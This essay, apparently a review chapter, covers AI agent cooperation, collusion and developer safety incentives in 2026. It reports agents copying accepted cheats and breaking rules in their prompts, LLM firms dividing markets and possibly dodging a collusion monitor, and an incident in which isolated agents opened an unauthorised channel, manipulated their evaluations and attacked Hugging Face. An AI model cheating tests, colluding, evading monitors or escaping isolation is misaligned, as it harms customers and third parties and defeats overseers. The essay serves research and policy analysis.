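Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted a persistent cheater in each to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

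Warnings about a cheat have to come before the record marks it as accepted. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% after the same warning when it had.

These rates may not apply to other models or tasks. About four fifths of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, an earlier study that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. Cheating also stopped spreading in the networks when the agents moved to a second problem, which none of them cheated on.

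Vaid's experiments reveal a risk for agreements among agents, although the agents in them were not in a social dilemma, since they didn't gain at one another's expense. An agent that treats a visible breach as permission could abandon an agreement after a single violation, even one that an inspector had caught. People who cooperate conditionally also hold back after others do, but they can at least see that holding back hurts the group.

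### Whether greater capability brings cooperation

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't expect cooperation to emerge as models become more capable. Developers train and test models on old text and fixed benchmarks, which don't react to what a model does, whereas models in use deal with people, companies and other AI systems that do.

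Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing AI booking agents make reservations they may not need, to be sure of a table for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because demand looks high. Tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done its job. They call this kind of optimisation self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the sooner those others change their behaviour.

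A more capable system might foresee such reactions. Trivedi and colleagues reply that the reactions to a new system have no precedent in its training data, and that people also react to being predicted. These are good reasons to think prediction is hard, but even perfect prediction wouldn't make a selfish player cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

A more serious objection to the argument of Trivedi and colleagues is that competition should leave the more cooperative agents in use, if users abandon agents that ruin restaurant bookings and regulators ban the worst. They answer that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings with identifiable partners and enough time to punish bad conduct before the damage builds up. AI agents often deal with strangers, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind another company.

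The CoopEval results partly support each position. Selection made cooperation more common when contracts or mediators were available. In one-shot dilemmas without them, Tewolde and colleagues expect selection to favour defection, as it has in earlier research on learning agents. Competition could therefore spread cooperative agents, but only after someone has built institutions that make cooperation in an agent's interest.

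### When agents cooperate against everyone else

Cooperation among agents can also be harmful, as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, review research in which simple learning programs set prices independently, without communicating, and settled on prices above the competitive level. Trivedi and colleagues cite a similar result for pricing agents that run on language models. Some apparent collusion may be accidental, since a program that explores too few options can get stuck at a high price.

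Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. Suppose two firms can each make products A and B. The first firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the second firm's costs are the reverse. The price of each product is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it sold.

| What the firms do | Profit of each firm | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Compete in both products | $1,444 | $63.33 |
| Each make only their cheaper product | $1,800 | $70.00 |

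The division is hard to sustain. If one firm secretly makes 20 units of the other's product, its profit rises to $2,000 and the other's falls to $1,200. Customers benefit because the price of that product drops to $60.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues gave language models these costs and this demand. Firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 soon specialised, although they couldn't talk to each other and weren't told to collude. But they often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did that, the price would be $57.50, lower than under ordinary competition. Specialisation is a warning sign of collusion, but it doesn't prove that customers paid more.

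*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a more alarming case of harmful cooperation from outside economics, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working in isolation on security tests. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to share discoveries and divide up tasks. They also organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents overcame their coordination problem without help, and their cooperation harmed Hugging Face and OpenAI.

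### Public rules and fines

General training in cooperativeness may not be enough if agents can both defect when people want cooperation and cooperate when people don't want it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) worry that training may fail to give a model the intended goals, and that agents that behave well alone may collude when they meet. Their paper *Institutional AI*, a companion to the paper by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, proposes governing agents from outside through a public list of rules that defines violations, their consequences and how an offender can return to good standing.

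Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in a market like the one above. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all models from 2025, in pairs of the same model or of two different ones. Enforcement worked as follows:

1. A program checks each firm's output and market share for signs that the firms have divided the market.
2. A firm that triggers the check first gets a public warning.
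3. If the signs persist, it pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100%.
4. As a last resort, the program suspends the firm from the market for several rounds.

A firm that returns to a competitive pattern for two rounds earns a credit that reduces its fines. The program can impose only the penalties on the public list. The researchers compared 90 runs each of this system, a market without rules, and a market in which the agents' instructions simply prohibited collusion.

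| | No rules | Written ban only | Public rules and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it. Vaid's agents also broke a rule in their instructions, so a prohibition in a prompt is weak protection when agents benefit from breaking it.

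Fines deter a selfish firm from colluding if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the numerical example, dividing the market adds $356 to each firm's profit per round. A fine of 35% would cost the firm $630, so it would deter collusion if the chance of paying it were at least 56%. With a fine of 100%, a chance of about 20% would be enough.

The threat alone was not enough in the experiment. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. A second weakness is that the program looked for market concentration and specialisation, the same measures that make up the collusion score. Agents may therefore have learned to avoid the pattern that brought fines while keeping prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that was the fines. A stronger test would measure what customers pay and give the firms time to look for loopholes.

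### Deciding who bears the loss

Even a small change to a rule can have large effects. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) kept the agents and their task the same and changed only what happened when a group failed. Three agents held unequal shares of 12 units of resources and had up to three rounds to contribute enough to a common fund. If they fell short, one of five rules determined which of them to eliminate. Elimination stood for consequences such as shutting an agent down or limiting its resources.

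Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models in 228 settings. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

| Who is eliminated if the fund falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the last round, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent chosen by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
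| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. A regulator that tested a rule on one model could therefore be badly wrong about its effect on another model, or on the next version of the same one.

When everyone shares the loss, the game resembles the climate game in which half of the student groups failed to avoid a likely disaster. Five of Chen's seven models almost never failed under this rule. The other two, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, failed more often, and they were the only ones that were not small, cheap models. Chen's agents had an easier problem than AI developers do, because they knew the exact target and were certain to suffer a loss if they missed it.

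Eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any setting. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and must contribute 10 in total. The two richer agents could cover this themselves. But if nobody contributes in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated and the other two survive, having lost nothing by waiting, with 11 units and more rounds in which to contribute.

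Chen tested whether the incentive or the wording mattered more by removing the sentence that named the poorest agent as the one to be eliminated, while leaving the payoffs unchanged. In one-round games, GPT-5.1 groups then eliminated the poorest agent 22% of the time instead of 81%. In three-round games the figure was 65%, because agents worked out the hidden rule from the first elimination. Hiding the rule therefore gives only brief protection. Placing the loss on the weakest party gives the others a reason to let the group fail, so it would be safer to avoid such a rule altogether.

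### Agents that write their own rules

Ostrom found that lasting communities usually let their members help make the rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents that power in a version of GovSim's fishery. Five agents proposed laws as short computer programs, previewed each law's effects and voted on it. The laws then ran automatically in every later round. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3.

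When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with self-government. This is promising but not conclusive, since the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, self-government made no clear difference, and only 2.5% of groups with laws survived without anyone starving.

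The agents proposed laws that could have saved the group. About one proposal in six would have removed a member whom the preview named, but only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. In a separate test, Rehm showed agents the same removal law in two forms. They voted for it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Most models were also much less willing to pass their own law when it turned out to remove them instead of someone else. This fits earlier research that Rehm summarises, in which models behaved less reliably when ethics and payoffs conflicted.

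A common reserve avoided much of this conflict, since these agents found it easier to agree on compensation than on who should lose. When the group began with 100 units in a treasury, the share of groups that survived without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised that share only to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

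Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents, several of which echo Ostrom's. One is that those who use a shared resource should help maintain it. In scientific publishing, for example, whoever runs a research agent would earn credits for good reviews and spend them on submissions. Unlike the preprint server's cap, this would let the number of papers grow as long as reviewing grew with it. But agents could write superficial reviews or praise one another's work, so someone would have to check the reviews.

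Other principles address differences between agents and people. Ten reviewers that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, so Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and model families and record each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'. Vaid's results support recording judgements this way. Törnberg would also hold the people or organisations that operate an agent accountable for it, because they can copy or replace an agent with a bad reputation. Humans would keep authority over the goals and the acceptable risks.

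Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that puts several of these proposals into practice. Researchers could test the proposals by giving identical groups of agents the same scientific problems under different rules, such as compulsory or voluntary reviewing, and comparing the discoveries they make and the rules they break.

An experimenter can impose a mediator or a schedule of fines on every agent in a simulation. In a real market, the agents belong to rival companies. A company whose agents profit from collusion or free riding has little reason to accept such rules unless a government requires it or its rivals accept them too.

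## Incentives that could make restraint pay for developers

Askell and colleagues point out that a company has no reason to spend more on responsible development once the money would earn more elsewhere. Incentives can change that by making carelessness more expensive, reducing the gain from winning alone, or making safety cheaper.

### Liability, fines and bankruptcy

Suppose a company would gain $200 million by skipping a safety test. Skipping it raises the chance of a $50 billion accident from 1% to 2%, which adds $500 million in expected damage, so society is better off if the company runs the test. A company that has to pay for all the damage will run it. It will still run it if courts hold it responsible for only half of such accidents, because skipping the test then costs it $250 million on average. If courts hold it responsible for less than 40% of them, it will skip the test.

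But as in the earlier example of a $1 trillion company, damages can't cost a company more than it is worth. Economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof." If the company in this example is worth $10 billion, skipping the test adds only $100 million (1% of its value) to its expected losses, half of the $200 million it gains. Liability here deters only companies worth more than $20 billion, and even they could escape it by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets.

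A fine for skipping the test works better here because it doesn't depend on a disaster. If inspectors catch one skipped test in five, any fine above $1 billion outweighs the gain, and a company worth $10 billion can pay that. However, inspectors have to know in advance which tests matter and whether a company ran them properly, which takes more information than a court needs to find out what went wrong in one accident.

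There is some evidence that raising the personal risk of unsafe choices may not be enough to deter them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who won or tied risked a setback if they had made unsafe choices. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe option, but they were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. The experiment didn't include fines, but it suggests that a penalty may work partly by assuring each company that its rivals will be careful too.

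### Compulsory insurance

A government can make a judgment-proof company face the full cost of an accident by requiring it to buy insurance. If the $10 billion company must insure itself for $50 billion, an insurer that knows whether the company ran the test will charge about $500 million more if it didn't. If the insurer can't tell, it will charge the same either way, and the company will have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem known as moral hazard. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes liability rules for AI agents, warns of this problem unless liability depends partly on verified safeguards.

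*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers have the most to contribute to preventing catastrophes that hurt bystanders, since customers already put some pressure on companies whose products hurt them. But insurers have underpriced risks to win business and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

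Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialist insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would then help pay for disasters the others caused, which would give it a reason to watch them. The rule would stop a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and has a commercial interest in such proposals. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also suggests a jointly owned insurer, through which developers could police each other and set minimum standards.

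Insurers, however, have been moving away from covering AI risks. In August 2026, they appeared to be preparing to exclude these risks (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). Allen wants the US government to help build an AI insurance market, but mainly so that businesses adopt AI faster (2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

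The size of the risk is a further obstacle to insuring developers. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance didn't even cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If insurers could offer the company in the example only $10 billion of cover, skipping the test would raise its premium by only about $100 million, and the company would skip it.

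### Licences and harmless innovation

Licensing lets a company release a model only after a regulator approves it. This puts all the revenue from the model at stake, so it can deter even a company with few assets. Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI in November 2026, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* But the regulator has to judge a model before anyone has used it widely, and companies may not believe it would ever bar them from the market. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, consider a complete ban on a powerful AI company implausible in most cases, noting that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour. They would instead slow offenders down with extra security checks.

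Licensing also delays harmless models. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use an evolutionary model to work out when regulation is worth that delay. Two teams race for a prize, and teams tend to copy whoever is doing better. A team that ignores safety works 1.5 times as fast but may suffer a setback that makes it lose everything. The table shows one team's payoff per unit of time when the risk of a setback is 50%, the prize is worth 1, and the race is so short that other factors don't matter.

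| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.75 | 0.375 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the unsafe option is *s* times as fast, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% for *s* = 1.5. But teams that copy success tend to become safe only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Above that level, a team does better by being safe when its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

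In the model, regulation helps only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, it slows down work that both teams would rather do quickly. Above 78%, they are mostly careful without it. If the unsafe option is three times as fast, the range is 67% to 89%. With more teams, the upper limit rises, because one reckless team is enough to win the race.

The results differ for a long race, in which teams earn more from their current products than they can expect from the distant prize. Most teams then act safely without regulation unless the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are both low. They can even be so cautious that less monitoring makes them better off.

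The threshold for regulation, a 33% risk of disaster, is so high because the calculation counts only the teams' own gains and losses. If a disaster also did as much harm to outsiders as the prize is worth, society would want both teams to be safe at any risk above 17%. If the harm to outsiders were nine times the value of the prize, the threshold would be about 3%.

### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

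A regulator seldom knows how risky a new technology is, so it can't be sure that a rule will do more good than harm. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, suggest letting development teams decide whether to commit to safety. Before the race, two teams can agree to work safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other team or an outside institution slows it down. A team that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but its rival will then ignore safety too.

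With the payoffs above, two teams get 0.5 each if they sign and 0.375 each if they don't, so both sign. If the risk of a setback is only 20%, two unsafe teams get 0.6 each, so neither signs and the agreement doesn't slow their harmless work. An institution that enforces such agreements only has to know whether the signatories kept their word. In the simulations, commitments reduced unsafe behaviour where it was harmful but not where it was useful. Punishing every unsafe team suppressed useful risk-taking.

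In the simulations, teams that signed an agreement and then broke it survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheater. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race.

The greater weakness is that teams sign voluntary agreements only to protect themselves. At a 20% risk of a setback, they would refuse to sign even if the setback did outsiders as much harm as the prize is worth and the public wanted the teams to act safely. Bova and colleagues therefore conclude that these agreements can't replace government targets when outsiders bear much of the harm.

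### Paying auditors to be vigilant

Governments could also license private auditors and require every AI company to hire one. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al.) models how to pay them. An auditor can buy good tools at a cost of 1 and catch 60% of unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none. Companies can see which the auditor chose. Under a bounty scheme, the government pays the auditor 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Under a vigilant scheme, it always pays 1.2 but takes it back if it finds the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows what the auditor earns.

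| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Paying auditors a bounty for catching unsafe companies defeats its own purpose. An auditor with good tools deters companies from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. The auditor is better off without the tools, and the companies then become unsafe again. Vigilant pay rewards the auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour. But if companies become safe whatever the auditor does, it can save money by lowering its standards, so some unsafe behaviour returns in the simulations.

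Vigilant pay works only if the government can discover what auditors missed. It has to pay auditors slightly more than the tools cost if it discovers every miss, and more than twice that cost if it discovers only half. Auditors could also collude with the companies they inspect, and companies might pay more for a lenient auditor. The evidence for vigilant pay comes only from simulations.

### Sharing the prize

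An alternative to punishing carelessness is to reduce what a company would gain by winning. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion.

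O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model to see whether it would also make the race safer. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race between two teams with public capabilities, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1. It assumes that each team values a donated dollar at 60 cents, whichever team donates it.

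| Share of the prize pledged | Probability of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 15% | 0.50 |
| All | 0% | 0.60 |

The company in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would donate about 10% of its profit, which would hardly slow the race. A much larger pledge would slow it and also benefit the competing teams, which would rather win a smaller prize than face a likely disaster. They would gain from pledging all their profit if they valued a donated dollar at more than 17 cents. However, a team already far enough ahead to take every safety precaution would lose by signing.

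An outsider would need to know only the winner's profits to enforce the clause, but companies could hide profits through accounting tricks. A company with extremely powerful AI might also be able to defy the courts. The clause covers only money, so it wouldn't restrain a company or state racing for military or political power.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists another option, in which companies share a windfall with one another. They could do this by holding shares in their rivals, known as cross-ownership. If each of the two teams in the table owned 20% of the other, the probability of disaster would fall from 67% to 56%. If each owned a third, it would be 42%, and if each owned half, it would be zero, because neither team would care which one won. The companies would need to be unable to sell the shares, because otherwise one that expected to win could buy back those held by its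 rivals.

Companies that share profits also have less reason to compete on price, so competition authorities might object. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises a similar concern about sharing control of an AI system, which could reduce the pressure to race but make collusion easier. Joint ownership of one system may also be hard to negotiate. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that two nations may build separate systems if they can't agree on what a joint one should do.

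### Safety as a public good

Published safety research is a public good, so developers tend to fund too little of it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $40 million. Together they would gain $100 million after covering the cost, but none of them would pay for it alone. A government could fund the project without knowing how each company behaves, although it would have to choose useful projects, and companies might spend their savings on making their models more capable.

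Developers could also fund the project through a threshold promise, which binds only once enough others have joined. If all five must sign and each then pays $20 million, nobody risks paying alone, and each gains $20 million by signing. But any of them can block the project or demand a discount. If four signatures are enough, no single company can block it, but companies again have a reason to free ride. A company that expects the other four to sign gains $40 million by staying out and only $20 million by joining. The windfall clause in Bova, Müller and Harack's model is a threshold promise that requires every competitor to sign.

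LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, study a similar threshold for voluntary safety norms. A group avoids harm if enough members follow the norm. A member gains from following it only if the chance that their choice decides the outcome, multiplied by the expected loss from failure, exceeds the resources they give up. Suppose following the norm takes 10% of a member's resources, failure would take 50% on average, and 60% of the group must follow it. A member then needs more than a 20% chance of being decisive. If every other member is equally likely to follow the norm or not, the chance is 37.5% in a group of five but only 14% in a group of twenty. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend starting with small groups and commitments that require few resources. They also find that cooperation is more likely when people think failure is dangerous.

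Reports of accidents and near misses can help every developer avoid the same mistakes, but a company that files one risks bad publicity and lawsuits. Strict liability can therefore discourage reporting unless the law protects companies that report promptly. The expert who proposed a jointly owned insurer also thinks governments could help competing developers and insurers share such reports.

Developers have less incentive to share safety knowledge when it also reveals information about capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, and a detailed accident report may show rivals what an unreleased model can do. A company that shares such knowledge may lose more by helping its rivals catch up than it gains from their becoming safer.

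Sharing could even make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities and *e* = 1, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to 1. If sharing cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.4, the probability of disaster would rise from 40% to 60%, unless the shared knowledge also made safety easier to achieve by enough to offset the smaller lead. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing tests and descriptions of failures instead of training methods, or by reporting to a body that removes sensitive details, though they would have to trust that body with their secrets.

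### One government or several

| Design | What it changes | Information needed | Main weakness | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Cost of an accident | Who caused the harm | Bankruptcy | One government |
| Fines and licences | Cost of skipping safety steps | Whether the company took them | Superficial testing, or moving abroad | One government |
| Compulsory insurance | Cost of carelessness before an accident | How careful each company is | Too little cover | One government |
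| Vigilant pay | Auditors' reward for good work | What auditors missed | Collusion | One government |
| Commitments with sanctions | Gain from breaking a promise | Whether signatories complied | Refusal to sign | Rivals and an enforcer |
| Windfall clause | Value of winning | The winner's profits | Hidden profits or refusal to pay | Rivals and courts |
| Cross-ownership | Cost of losing | Who owns which shares | Sale of the shares, or collusion | Rivals and competition authorities |
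| Shared research and reports | Cost of safety | What is safe to reveal | Withholding useful findings | Rivals, perhaps with one government's help |
| Public funding | Cost of safety | Which research is useful | Savings spent on capability | One government |
| Threshold promises | Risk of acting alone | Who has signed | Free riding or vetoes | Rivals |

A government can act alone if the leading developers are based in its territory or depend on customers there. It can make foreign companies meet its rules before they sell in its market, but it has little influence over a model that a foreign company uses only internally, and none over one that a foreign army uses. If the main rivals are in different countries and safety work slows development, penalties in one country help the developers in the other. The governments would then have to impose similar penalties, and each would need a way to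 check that the other was enforcing them.

Private contracts can bind developers in different countries, but only if courts can make the winner pay. Publicly funded safety research depends least on other governments, because rivals abroad can use it without signing an agreement. They will want to use it if it makes their own models safer at little cost, but the government funding it must take care not to help them catch up.

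## Attempts by rival companies to coordinate in 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several rival AI companies said publicly that the industry should improve its models more slowly. If the companies are in an assurance game, hearing this from one another could be enough to make them slow down, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by carrying on. Their conduct since then is some evidence of which game they are in, although less than three months had passed by early December.

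### Promises that depend on rivals

Early in 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it asks of the whole industry. This approach resembles the behaviour of conditional cooperators in public-goods experiments. It stops a careless rival from exploiting Anthropic's most burdensome precautions, but if every company waits for the others, none will take them. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

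The US government itself held back some models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government can evidently stop a release without a new law. But officials acted with few rules and little transparency, so neither company could be sure that its rivals would face the same limits.

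In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control. They added that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. They wanted Washington to back international work on tools that would make it possible to slow AI development down. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

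The open letter asked for the ability to slow down, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, distinguishes from a request to slow down now. Signing required little sacrifice, and an employee's signature doesn't bind the employer. But the signatures were public, and John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed partly because he thought the letter would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A company that would like to slow down may still race if it thinks its rivals don't know that coordination might be necessary.

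The signatories also wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. If they are right, goodwill would not have been enough to coordinate a slowdown in July, because companies that wanted one had no reliable way to check on one another.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei's essay of 12 September tried to supply part of what was missing. By pacing, Amodei means that companies continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm this. He proposed three steps:

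1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
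3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for other companies. Evaluators inside a company could reveal shortcuts in its testing that rivals can't see, and Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any later promise about pace. Offering it is also better evidence of good faith than calling for regulation.

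Amodei did not want to rely on voluntary action alone. The same day, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei within hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators, a promise that outsiders can check. Musk replied "Dario is right", which committed his company to nothing specific. A company that intended to keep racing could have given the same reply. Berkowitz also notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres.

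In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei later described another way for good practices to spread, which he called a race to the top. He recalled asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he wrote, the other companies almost always became more interested in that practice.

If Amodei is right, competition for staff can reward some kinds of restraint without any agreement. This should work best for practices that job applicants notice and value, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to encourage restraint that only a few insiders can see or that greatly reduces the value of employees' shares. Amodei also acknowledges that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over rivals but speeds up the whole field.

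### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each layer can catch what the previous one missed. For example, if engineers in a hurry weaken a control and their colleagues overlook it, an outside auditor could report it to the board.

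The signatories called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditors, and no public body checks whether the companies comply. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, so a company could satisfy all four layers while improving its models as fast as it can. The accord therefore covers much of Amodei's first step but leaves out the central part of his second.

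This fits the administration's wish to keep the American lead. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard, though one that leaves questions about governance open. In 17 days, the number of companies promising independent audits had risen from one to six. The six include Meta and Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's chips. However, a pledge to work with independent auditors is weaker than a promise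 to give them employee-level access.

In the terms used by Askell and colleagues, audits can raise a company's confidence that its rivals are being careful, but they do little to change what it gains by being careless. The accord therefore suits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, and even in an assurance game it works only if rivals learn what the auditors find. It resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than the nuclear industry's inspections, which have the backing of a government regulator.

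A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has long treated false public claims about privacy and security as deceptive. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Lina Khan, the FTC's former chair, thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. But an administration that prefers not to regulate the companies is unlikely to test how far the FTC's powers go.

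In early December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed another joint pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. They promise "a human-centred approach" to AI. An inspector would struggle to say what conduct breaks such a promise, so rivals can infer little from a company's signature about how it will behave.

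### The antitrust problem

American law makes it risky for companies to agree on more than this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's company and Google under Section 1, in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want a court order against the agreement and triple damages for all subscribers in the United States.

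The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint built almost entirely from what executives said in public:

- On 12 September, Amodei proposed coordination and wrote that some of it would need a waiver from antitrust law. The plaintiffs treat his essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.
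- Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law.
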